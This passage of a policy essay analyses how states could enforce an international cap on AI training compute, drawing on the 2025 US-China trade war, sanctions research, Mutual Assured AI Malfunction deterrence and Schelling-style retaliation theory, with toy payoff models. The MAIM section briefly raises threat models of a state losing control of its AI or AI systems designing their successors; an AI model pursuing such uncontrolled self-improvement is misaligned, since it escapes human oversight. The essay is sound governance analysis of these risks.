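| 28–31 May | Stops some exports of chip-design software and aviation equipment, and accuses China of breaking the Geneva deal | Denies it and accuses Washington of adding new restrictions |
| 9–12 June, London | Agrees a framework for a new truce | Issues export licences to some magnet producers |
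| July | Lifts the software controls and allows H20 sales | Allows more rare-earth exports |
| Late September | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | |
| 9–10 October | Threatens a 100% tariff and controls on critical software | Announces controls on foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths |
| 30 October, Busan | Agrees to cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 points and suspend the blacklist extension for a year | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year and buy soybeans |

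China answered every new American tariff within three days, at first largely in kind, with tariffs of its own. By April the rates were so high that further increases made little difference, and Newsday (2025) describes them as amounting to a trade embargo. China's rare-earth licences put a different kind of pressure on the United States, because American manufacturers couldn't quickly find another supplier.

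The Geneva truce began to break down after 16 days. Washington thought China had promised to resume rare-earth exports and was holding back licences, while Beijing thought the new technology controls violated the agreement. In London the two governments made the controls part of the deal, and that truce lasted longer. China's October measures were far broader than those of April. They would have required foreign companies to get China's permission to sell products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Three weeks later, both sides agreed to suspend their newest measures.

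Each government could end the October confrontation by lifting restrictions it had only recently imposed, without repealing its older controls or admitting that it had been wrong. CSIS's *London Calling* had described the truces of May and June as ceasefires that left the underlying disputes unresolved, and that description also fits the Busan truce. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, concluded that the outcome vindicated China's strategy of proportional retaliation and its use of rare earths.

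The two governments still disagreed about what they had settled. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced the effective removal of all the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. But the licensing rules of April 2025 remained in force, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reported a week after the summit. A year later Bessent was still pressing China to fully keep its promises. The two governments nonetheless extended the truce in November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

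### What carries over to an AI breach

None of this was a response to a breach of an AI limit. Washington's demands ranged from fentanyl to farm exports, so China would have found it hard to end the dispute by meeting any one of them. A would demand only that B go back under the cap, and could promise to lift its measures when B did, which should make a settlement easier. But the breach would be harder to undo than a tariff, because B can't easily give back a model it has trained.

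Delay would also help B. The first American tariff came 271 days before the Busan truce, and B needs about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If A relied on measures that only punish, and negotiations took as long as in 2025, B could nearly finish a second forbidden model before the talks ended.

A country could also trade away its sanctions for something other than compliance. In April 2025 China restricted rare earths in reply to American tariffs, and Washington restricted the H20, an AI chip. Three months later Washington gave up the chip restriction to get the rare earths back. If A banned chip sales after a breach and B cut off A's minerals, the two could make the same exchange. Trade would return to normal, but B would still be above the cap. A could guard against this by stockpiling minerals before signing the AI limit, or by refusing to lift the chip ban for anything except compliance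 with the cap. That refusal would be hard to maintain once factories in A began to close.

Fear of counter-retaliation can also stop a government from acting. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump may just have been defending a colleague. But if a trade truce can make a government hesitate over a suspected smuggler, it could also make A hesitate over a suspected breach that inspectors hadn't yet proved.

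Counter-retaliation doesn't always come at once, however. China threatened countermeasures the day after the cloud rule appeared, saying the rule ran counter to what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports by two months. Beijing may have wanted to protect the trade talks, or to keep the ban for later. A government can still use a suspended control as leverage, and a short extension lets China threaten to restore the ban every few weeks.

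China was less patient in August 2026, when it answered several American restrictions in a single day with tighter controls on drone parts, bans on dealings with seven American organisations and its first national-security investigation into a category of imports, office printers and copiers. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) lists American measures on goods ranging from cotton and snacks to chips. If B responded to A's answer in this way, A might struggle to tell which of B's measures would end if A lifted its own.

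### How often sanctions change policy

The 2025 exchange is one case between two unusually powerful economies. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War. It scores each one on how far the target met the sender's demands and how much the sanctions contributed, and counts 34% as at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the sender wanted a modest change, and about 30% when it wanted a major change of policy or tried to weaken an adversary's military. A demand that B abandon an AI programme it considers vital to its security would belong in one of these two harder groups. Sanctions also worked better against friends and close trading partners than against adversaries.

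Robert Pape thinks even 34% is far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others, that some of the remaining targets had never given in, and that some of the disputes weren't sanctions cases. By his count, only about 4% of the 115 cases were successes.

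Both figures may understate how useful the threat of sanctions is. Daniel Drezner argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many targets give in before the sender imposes any sanctions. If so, the sanctions that governments do impose are disproportionately the ones that were likely to fail. A's threat could therefore deter breaches well even if sanctions imposed after a breach often fail. But if B breaches despite the threat, A is dealing with one of the harder cases.

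The gap between 30% and 4% matters for whether A should try sanctions before it races. With the original payoffs, A gets 1 in each period if both states race and 0 if it keeps to the cap while B races. Suppose A keeps to the cap for one period and applies sanctions. If they work, both states return to the cap for good and A gets 3 in each period from then on. If they fail, A races. At δ = 0.9, A loses 1 by waiting, and each percentage point in the chance of success adds 0.18 to its expected payoff, so sanctions are worth trying if that chance is above about 6%. If A also loses 1 in trade, the threshold rises to about 11%. A should clearly try sanctions if the estimates of Hufbauer and colleagues are right, but not if Pape's are, unless a race is dangerous enough to make waiting worthwhile anyway.

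## Sabotage and military force as answers

A chip ban would delay B's second run of 10^27 FLOP by only about ten weeks, because B would keep the chips it already had. An attack could destroy those chips. At the price of Colossus's chips, 100,000 replacements would cost about $3.5 billion. Even if B could buy them at once, rebuilding its data centre would take about four months at the fastest pace anyone has managed so far. A second run from scratch would then take another 290 days, so B would wait more than a year for its next forbidden model.

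Sabotage and military force are cross-domain answers that can stop B's training run whatever B decides. A also needs few chips of its own to use them, so it might be able to interrupt a run it could never match. But A would have to attack property, and possibly people, in a country that hadn't attacked it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that states joining a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), around a similar threat. They expect great powers to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. On their account, a government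 that foresaw this response wouldn't start such a project.

The attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert interference in a training run to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds the energy supply to the possible targets. Each step is a warning to the rival that a worse one may follow, and the last could lead to war.

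The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. But in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would attack when it saw a threatening project, without waiting for anyone to use the finished AI. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

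MAIM doesn't require a treaty, but its defenders think it could lead to one. They argue that a wary government wouldn't agree to halt development unless someone could detect violations and stop them. They also think the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

### Seeing the breach in time

B's run passes the cap of 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days and finishes after about 290. An attack would do the most good during the roughly 260 days in between, when the run is both unlawful and incomplete. If B used 500,000 chips, this period would last only about 52 days.

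Once a training run is over, an attack can't get rid of the model. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training normally leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train might run on a few. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone, so even if a state sincerely offered to delete its model, its rival couldn't verify the deletion.

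Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real advance, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms, which are harder to see than buildings. Spying more intensively would help, but the other side would know that the same spies could steal secrets to speed up their own country's programme.

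Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least recommends transparency. Both points are fair, but a threat of attack makes each mistake much more harmful. At the false-alarm rate of 10% per period used earlier, A would attack a lawful data centre about once every ten periods. An agreement with inspectors should make such mistakes rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

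### Agreeing where the line lies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would not tolerate if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja identify one such step, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human involvement. They report that David Abecassis of MIRI thinks this process might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. They reply that most projections give it months or years.

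They also think a line can work without being exact. The United States has indicated that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be. But a state can stay well clear of that line by doing nothing, whereas AI companies could approach a vague line on AI through ordinary commercial work.

An AI limit gives A and B a more exact line than MAIM does. It defines which runs are breaches, but it doesn't settle which breaches justify an attack. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP breaks the cap, but few governments would risk a war over it. B could also stay under the cap and use a lawful model to automate its AI research, which is the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A would then have to either tolerate the danger or attack a state that had kept the agreement.

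### Reaching the chips

The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with two colleagues at RAND, that neither could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker when A wants to stop a single training run, which may be in one place. But B could resume the run elsewhere, because developers save their progress as they go. If A destroyed the data centre on day 200, B might need only another 90 days on 100,000 chips at a different site to finish.

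Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are easy to disrupt for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Protecting them would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research. AI projects may become harder to disrupt as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a year from now B could get the same capability in the same time with about 33,000 chips, or as few as 1,700.

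Stronger protection could also make the remaining threats more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missiles alone. A would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a narrow safe range in which a project's security is good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

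Some of MAIM's critics would deliberately move out of that range. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden parts of their AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. An AI limit might be compatible with stronger walls and spare capacity, but not with hidden chips, because inspectors can't count them.

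### Whether the threat would deter

Even if inspectors find B's run in time and A can disable it, B may still think the run worth attempting. Mazarr's RAND group observed that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as his own view, not the institute's.

The earlier payoffs show how much this matters. B gets 3 by keeping the cap and 5 by breaching it alone. Let h be the chance that A stops the run before B benefits, and let k be what B loses in the attack beyond the run itself, such as its chips. A stopped breach leaves B with 3 − k, so B is deterred if

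h(3 − k) + 5(1 − h) ≤ 3, which simplifies to h ≥ 2/(2 + k).

If k is 0, A has to stop every run, because B risks nothing by trying. If k is 1, A has to stop two runs in three, and if k is 2, half of them. B's patience doesn't appear in the formula, so sabotage can deter even a very impatient government if it comes early enough. The threat to race couldn't deter a B with δ = 0.4, because the punishment came later than the gain.

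Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might go ahead anyway. They think the threat would still slow such a state, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the state also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. That would help A justify an attack, but the attack would be just as risky.

### The reply, and the will to risk it

If A attacked B, B could retaliate against A's data centres, or against something A values more. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think that a threat of sabotage can be deterred. They note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

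How much risk of war A would accept depends on how much it would lose in one. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that an attack has an even chance of bringing B back under the cap for good. Success is worth 30 to A (3 in every period). A gets 0 if the attack fails or if it waits while B races alone. If A would lose 100 in a war, it should attack only if the chance of war is below 15%. If it would lose 1,000, the limit is 1.5%.

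Suppose A thinks B's AI is so dangerous that B's racing is worth −10 to A in each period, and that joining the race wouldn't help. Waiting is then worth −100 in all, and A would accept a 65% chance of the smaller war or a 6.5% chance of the larger. Barnett's argument about enforcement follows this logic. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others, though he concedes that leaders may be unwilling to use force and that deterrence would then be too weak.

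His argument is strongest for a government that would hold back even if its rivals didn't. Under a mutual limit, a government gives up much less by holding back, because its rival holds back too. A may have signed because it wanted calmer relations with B or expected to lose a race, and neither motive would make it willing to risk a war.

Mazarr also questions how much A would gain by attacking. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one country control over the others. If he is right, B's run of 10^27 FLOP might give B only a modest advantage, and A would be risking a war to prevent something it could tolerate. He also worries that two governments watching each other for the decisive moment would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

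### When a state fears for its survival

A state might attack even if Mazarr is right about the technology, because its decision depends on what it believes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how other countries would react if the United States seemed likely to obtain powerful AI well before them. It isn't clear that such AI would let one country overpower a nuclear-armed rival. But a government that feared for its country's survival might still take preventive action, even at some risk of nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely.

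This danger exists even without an AI limit or a breach of one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A breach would increase the danger, because B would have shown that it wanted an advantage enough to break its word.

Patell and Guest propose that the leading state reassure the others that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments that would hurt its own interests if it broke them, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for its AI models. They admit that promises made now may not bind a country that later becomes far more powerful, and that its leaders or their aims may change. However, the reassurance needn't be complete, because rivals who doubt that domination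 is possible, or who expect to catch up, may need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

B could try this after its breach, but promises of restraint are more believable from a state with a record of restraint, and B has just broken a promise about AI. B would probably have to offer something A could check, such as inspectors at every site where the new model runs. If A's main fear is that B will lose control of its AI, no promise about how B intends to use it will help.

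### Whether the limit survives an attack

If A's attack stops B's run and B doesn't strike back, both states are again training at or below 10^26 FLOP, and in that sense the limit has survived. But A would then need to know that B was staying under the cap, and the attack gives B a strong reason to keep A from finding out.

Inspections like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues also reveal to a potential attacker where the chips are. After an attack, B might expel the inspectors and scatter its remaining chips. Barnett thinks governments could reverse such hiding more easily than they could reverse the spread of chips to many owners, but only with a great deal of political support. He also expects that a war between the United States and China would make talks on verification impossible and increase the pressure to build more advanced AI. Barnett and Scher foresee a slower decline, in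 which mutual threats of sabotage replace an agreement once one side catches the other cheating. They rate the risk of war as high in that situation and low under an internationally agreed halt.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. That would make it safer for each to reveal where its chips are, but it would also protect a state that cheated. An agreement could instead permit attacks only in defined circumstances, as the MIRI draft does with its "protective actions". If a joint inspectorate had confirmed the breach and A hit only the site of the forbidden run, B's leaders might find it easier to let the inspectors back in. If they kept the inspectors out, B could use 50,000 chips in places A didn't know about to complete another run of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months.

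## Whether the violator can read the answer as limited

After an attack on its data centre, B would have to judge whether A was punishing one training run or starting a war. Milder responses raise a similar problem. B has a reason to go back under the cap if it thinks A will stop once the breach stops, but if it thinks A has begun something larger, it would expect going back to leave it exposed. Lewis notes in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats* that deterrence assumes opponents will interpret threats correctly, although some may misread them. Punishments that a state carries out depend on the same assumption and may also be misread.

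### Answering in the same language

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that governments tend to retaliate in the field where the offence took place, even against enemies to whom they owe no courtesy. If the Soviet government restricted the travel of American diplomats, American officials first thought of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fishing or trade. Schelling called this responding "in the same language" and compared it to tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it.

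A government, unlike a dog, can read an explanation of its punishment, but Schelling gives several reasons why it still helps if the punishment resembles the offence. The resemblance makes coincidence unlikely, shows that the punisher still accepts some rules, and helps the other side predict the punishment for further misconduct. Explanations alone are weaker because they take little effort and officials of the same government may contradict one another. An action usually requires some sacrifice and proves that somebody in authority approved it.

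Schelling's main example came from the Gulf of Tonkin. In August 1964 Washington reported two attacks by North Vietnamese torpedo boats on American destroyers. About twelve hours after the second reported attack, 64 American aircraft struck naval installations in five North Vietnamese ports. Schelling thought nobody could doubt what the raids were for. He argued that it would have been harder to tell retaliation from opportunism if the United States had waited a week, hit airfields instead or come back every day.

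Schelling also distinguished between responding to improve one's military position and responding to punish a broken rule. China entered the Korean War mainly to stop the Americans from conquering the whole peninsula. The Tonkin raids did only modest damage, so punishment was the obvious explanation. Responding to a breach by racing to build AI serves both purposes. A might train a 10^27 FLOP model to punish B, but A would also want the model, so B couldn't tell from the run alone whether A would stop after punishing it.

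### What makes retaliation recognisable

The deterrence scholar Ron Gurantz writes in *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression* (2023) that the target has to understand that the action punishes a specific provocation, is limited, and will stop if the provocations stop. Otherwise, the target may mistake the action for aggression and feel compelled to hit back. In *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2024), he argues that in-kind retaliation is essentially symbolic because its resemblance to the original attack makes its purpose clear. He uses this to explain why governments often default to in-kind threats and why cross-domain threats often lack credibility.

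The closest match among his cases comes from Korea. In 2022 North Korea launched eight missiles into the sea east of the peninsula, and South Korea and the United States responded by launching eight into the same waters. When North Korea flew drones across the border, South Korea flew its own into the North.

Retaliation that differs in kind from the offence can still be recognisable as a response to it if the target is connected to the offence. In June 1993 the United States fired missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in Baghdad, after evidence linked the service to a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the building the "closest thing to the provocation". Gurantz thinks the strike probably did little to reduce Iraq's capacity for such operations. The United States could have hurt Iraq as much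 by hitting something else, but the reason for the strike would have been less obvious.

In 1996 Iraqi forces attacked Kurds in the north of Iraq. The United States couldn't reach those forces because its allies wouldn't let it use their bases, so it struck unrelated air defences in the south. The American commander said that a timely response mattered more than the damage. Gurantz thinks the speed of the strikes helped make their purpose clear, as did the established American practice of punishing Iraq with limited air strikes. France nevertheless objected that the targets had nothing to do with the offence.

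France's objection shows that an ally found the strikes hard to justify, but not that Iraq misread them. Most of Gurantz's evidence concerns how governments chose their targets. It is much weaker evidence of how the other side understood those choices, and experiments and crisis data are better for that.

### The problem in space

Matching isn't always practical, and it may not be in space, the field that mainly interests Gurantz. If the United States answered the loss of a satellite by destroying a Chinese one, China might gladly accept the exchange, because the United States depends on satellites more than any other country does. Vincent Manzo makes the same point about cyberspace. Debris from the destroyed satellite could also damage other countries' satellites, and a government with poor surveillance of space might mistake a limited reply for an unlimited attack. Retaliation could also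 make attacks in orbit seem normal.

Retaliating on the ground avoids creating debris in orbit but is harder to explain. Gurantz thinks that if the United States bombed a naval base or a railway bridge, the other side would suspect it of preparing for a wider war or simply taking an opportunity. A ground station that controls satellites would be a more recognisable target. But the threat to destroy it would deter only a state that valued its satellites, and an attack on it could kill people. American officers draw this contrast when they say that "satellites don't have mothers". Dauntless Space argues that American planners underestimate how hard it is to decide what damage elsewhere would be equivalent to an attack in space.

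Among cross-domain answers to an AI breach, a tariff on B's cars is like the attack on the railway bridge, because nothing about it suggests a connection with a training run. Chip controls are closer to the attack on the ground station, since B needs chips to repeat the breach. They also avoid that attack's main weaknesses, because they kill nobody and B probably values its chip supply highly, but A might have wanted to restrict chips anyway.

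A missile strike on the data centre where B trained its model would be as closely connected to the offence as the 1993 strike in Baghdad. Gurantz thinks a state might accept an attack on its territory as fitting retaliation, because states often take aggressive action against one another's territory. He is much more doubtful about an attack that kills people in return for the loss of an unmanned machine. The same doubt would apply to a strike that killed people at the data centre, because B's unlawful training run hasn't directly killed anyone.

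### Three answers to B's run

Nobody has observed how a government interprets retaliation for a breach of AI limits, so this section relies on the hypothetical example of A and B. Suppose A quietly raises its cap and starts a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips. The run is lawful for the first 29 days, and even after that it may look from outside like a series of lawful runs. B might not learn about it for months. B also might not know that A has discovered B's run, in which case B has no reason to see A's run as retaliation.

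The timing could mislead B too. Suppose A secretly had 500,000 chips and finished its model 58 days after discovering the breach. If B thought A had only 100,000, it would expect the run to have taken 289 days. When A said the run was a response to the breach, B would conclude that A had started it 231 days before the discovery. A quick training run could therefore look like a plan A had made long before, unlike the quick reply in the Gulf of Tonkin, where speed made the connection clearer.

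Instead, A could publish its evidence within days, announce a single run of 10^27 FLOP at a named site, invite B's inspectors to watch, and promise to return to the cap afterwards. This is the closest AI equivalent to launching eight missiles in response to eight launches.

Schelling's work on limited war suggests that the size of the run matters. He argued that rivals who can't negotiate freely tend to settle on conspicuous limits, such as a river or a complete ban on poison gas. A rule allowing "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. If A trained a model at 3 × 10^26, B might wonder why A had chosen that number and whether it would go further. A run of 10^27 would match B's. When it ends, the original cap is the natural place to return to, because both governments have already signed it. But Schelling also warned that an unprecedented act becomes easier the second time, and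 A will have exceeded the cap once.

B would need more patience than North Vietnam did during the Tonkin raids, because the announced run lasts 290 days. A's government could change during that time, or its developers could press for another run. Inspectors at one site also can't rule out a second run elsewhere, so B would have more reason to trust A if inspectors could visit all of A's large data centres. If A publishes its evidence, it might expose the spies who supplied it.

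A chip embargo would be much easier to see, since B would notice within weeks that deliveries had stopped, but B might not connect it with the breach. Washington already restricts chip exports to China for other reasons, so Beijing could easily mistake a new control for an extension of those restrictions. A would have to name the run of 10^27 FLOP as its reason and state what would end the embargo, such as 60 days in which inspectors at B's large data centres found no run above 10^26 FLOP. The condition must be something that B can do and A can check. If A demanded that B delete the model, B could never prove that it had, and A would always have an excuse to continue the embargo.

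Some invented numbers show how much these details could matter. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A has a wider plan, meaning that it would keep racing or keep the embargo whatever B did. Otherwise A only wants to enforce the cap. Let w be the chance that a government with a wider plan would choose a particular answer, and e the chance that one that only wanted to enforce the cap would choose it. Once B has seen the answer, Bayes' rule puts its suspicion of a wider plan at

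0.4w/(0.4w + 0.6e).

A government that meant to keep racing would usually prefer secrecy and rarely invite inspectors, because inspectors would see that it hadn't stopped. The table expresses these tendencies as percentages.

| A's answer | w | e | B's suspicion afterwards | B should go back if its suspicion is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cap increase | 45% | 10% | 75% | 67% |
| Announced and inspected run | 5% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
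| Embargo without conditions | 30% | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Embargo with stated conditions | 20% | 30% | 31% | 33% |

The last column uses the earlier payoffs. If A is racing, B gets 1 in each period by racing too. B gets 3 by going back under the cap if A also stops, and 0 if A doesn't. Suppose the embargo lowers B's payoff by 3 in each period, as the loss of all trade did before. B then gets 5 by staying above the cap. If it goes back under, it gets 6 if A lifts the embargo and 3 if A doesn't.

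B therefore keeps racing after the silent increase but stops after the inspected run. The conditions make just enough difference for the embargo to work, but they don't reassure B much, because a rival can also announce conditions and later claim that B hasn't met them. If a joint inspectorate decided when the embargo ended, a government with a wider plan would have less reason to choose it. If w fell to 5%, B's suspicion would fall to 10%.

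B could also go back under the cap for one period and see what A did. With the inspected run and δ = 0.9, this would be worth trying even if B were 95% sure that A meant to keep racing, because B would risk losing 1 once for a chance to gain 2 in every period. After a silent increase, the trial would be useless if B couldn't see whether A had stopped.

### Building the connection beforehand

A would have to explain much of this in words, and Gurantz doubts that words are enough. In February 2008, just over a year after China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, the United States shot down a US satellite. Washington said the satellite was out of control and dangerous, but Russia, China and many space experts saw the shootdown as a response to China's test. Gurantz concludes that people judge an action more by how it looks than by the official explanation, so an attack that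 looks unrelated to the provocation will seem unrelated even if the attacker calls it retaliation. This is plausible, but observers in his example disbelieved a government that denied retaliating, and they might treat one that admitted it differently.

In *Deterrence Warning Messages*, a guide for NATO, Michaels argues that how a government communicates a threat can matter as much as what it threatens. Words may be especially important for AI because a training run, unlike an air raid, is visible to few outsiders, and B can't infer anything from a run it doesn't know about.

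Gurantz's remedy is to link offence and punishment long before anyone needs the link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration declared that it would treat an attack on any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. The term "weapons of mass destruction" grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together despite their differences. Gurantz suggests that this may have allowed Washington to hint at a nuclear response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons in the Gulf War. Such a link works only if both governments recognise it and each knows that the other does.

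For space, he considers three ways to create the connection. The United States could repeat the same response until others recognised it, but that would be escalatory. It could negotiate an agreement, which he thinks has no chance. That leaves a long public campaign of declarations, changes in domestic law, diplomatic ceremonies and military exercises. He suggests terms such as "critical military infrastructure", which would put satellites in the same category as some targets on the ground. He admits the campaign might fail, because rivals would have good reason to reject the new categories.

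An agreement is much more realistic for AI, because A and B would have to negotiate one anyway to create the limit. They could write into it that each state's right to buy the other's chips depends on keeping to the cap. B would then have accepted the link between chip sales and the cap before it broke the rule. An embargo would still be a cross-domain response, but B might come to see it as losing one half of a bargain after breaking the other half. Gurantz argues that states can sometimes redefine cross-domain threats as in-kind in this way. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require public statements.

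A would have to protect this connection after signing the agreement. If it kept adding chip controls for commercial or military reasons, B would again struggle to tell which one punished a breach. A could reserve a particular measure for breaches, such as a complete halt to sales of chips it normally licensed, but that would limit its freedom in other disputes. The United States has used sanctions to punish so many kinds of conduct that other governments readily recognise them as punishment, but it may be much less clear what a country has to do to get them lifted.

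### When a clear answer still fails

B might understand that A's answer is limited and pretend otherwise. If B called A's matching training run a bid for supremacy, it could justify a second run of its own and win sympathy abroad. This would be harder if a joint inspectorate had confirmed B's breach, but B's own public might never hear about the finding.

The Gulf of Tonkin raids are also a poor example of clear retaliation. Gurantz notes that the second attack on the American destroyers almost certainly never happened. Later revelations also suggest that President Johnson ordered the raids more to impress voters at home than to send a message to North Vietnam. A could likewise retaliate for a breach that never happened if its inspectors raised a false alarm. B would know that it had kept to the cap, so even a response that exactly matched the alleged breach would look like a pretext.

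The raids also failed to persuade North Vietnam to back down. In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign that lasted until 1968, but North Vietnam did not abandon the war. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on the website of the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, says the threats and bombing of 1964 and 1965 closely resembled the models of Schelling and other theorists. Some people suspected officials of deliberately applying those models. History News Network describes Schelling's approach as "sending signals with force". The resemblance doesn't prove that his theory caused the campaign, and by his own standard repeated raids were less clear than a single one. But a government can understand a punishment and still think its goal is worth enduring it, as B might if it saw AI as vital to its survival.

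A clearly limited answer can also be too mild to deter. With the payoffs used here, a one-period race is an example. Schelling accepted that a government may sometimes want to shock its opponent instead of being predictable. The United States keeps some of this unpredictability in its space policy by promising to respond at a time and place, and in a manner and domain, of its choosing.

A could leave the severity of its answer vague while making clear what would end it. Suppose A promises to race for either one period or three, then stop if inspectors confirm that B is back under the cap. If B thinks the two lengths are equally likely, the threat deters B when δ is at least about 0.65, compared with 0.54 if B were certain the race would last three periods.

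## Evidence on which kind of answer escalates

In *One if by Land, and Two if by Sea*, Gannon (2022) studied 412 international crises between 1918 and 2015 and found that cross-domain contests were the most common kind. They were less violent than contests within one domain and lasted no longer. Gurantz argues that retaliation in the same domain is easier to understand, which would suggest that crises confined to one domain are calmer, but Gannon found no such advantage.

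This is surprising even without Gurantz's argument, because a large war tends to involve armies, navies and air forces. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that crossing into another domain is dangerous in itself.

Governments choose how to answer, and they may cross domains mainly in disputes they don't want to fight over, so A would not necessarily calm a dispute by crossing domains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of serious disputes and 20% of minor ones turn violent whatever anyone does. If states cross domains in 30 of 100 serious disputes and 70 of 100 minor ones, 32% of the cross-domain disputes turn violent, compared with 48% of the others. The choice of domain has no effect in this example, but crossing domains appears to calm disputes considerably.

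Gannon's study is also about domains of military conflict. A state that answers a land invasion with a naval blockade has crossed domains in this sense, but it is still using armed force. Answering a banned training run with a tariff is a different sort of move, so the 412 crises are at best indirect evidence about it.

### What comes before a longer crisis

Gannon also worked on *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024), a study of individual acts within crises. The researchers divided written histories of 475 crises into 7,126 steps, one for each sentence that described a relevant event. The median crisis had 13 steps. They trained a statistical model to use what had happened so far in a crisis to predict how many steps remained, and tested it on crises it hadn't seen. They treated an act as escalatory if it made the model predict a longer crisis.

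Douglass and colleagues compared the results with two older theories. In the deterrence model, a forceful act makes the opponent back down, while in the spiral model it makes the opponent hit back. Neither theory fit the results well. Crises tended to last longer after ultimatums, mobilisations, weapons tests and broken-off negotiations, and to end sooner after surrenders, large territorial gains and, to a lesser degree, battles. The researchers think fighting can end a crisis because it shows both sides who would win. Crises also lasted longer after new military alliances and changes of government, which make the outcome harder to predict.

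The finding about ultimatums is a problem for A, because B could easily call the stated conditions of an embargo an ultimatum. But governments may issue ultimatums mostly in disputes that were already hard to settle. Douglass and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and can't show which acts prolong a crisis.

Their measure of escalation also leaves out how intense a dispute becomes. If A destroyed B's data centre and B gave in within a week, the crisis would be short, and the model would tend to count the attack as calming, though most people would call it a serious escalation. The steps don't measure time very well either, since a historian might cover a year of sanctions in one sentence and an afternoon of fighting in five. The histories also often describe mediation near the end, which may partly explain why mediation seems to end crises.

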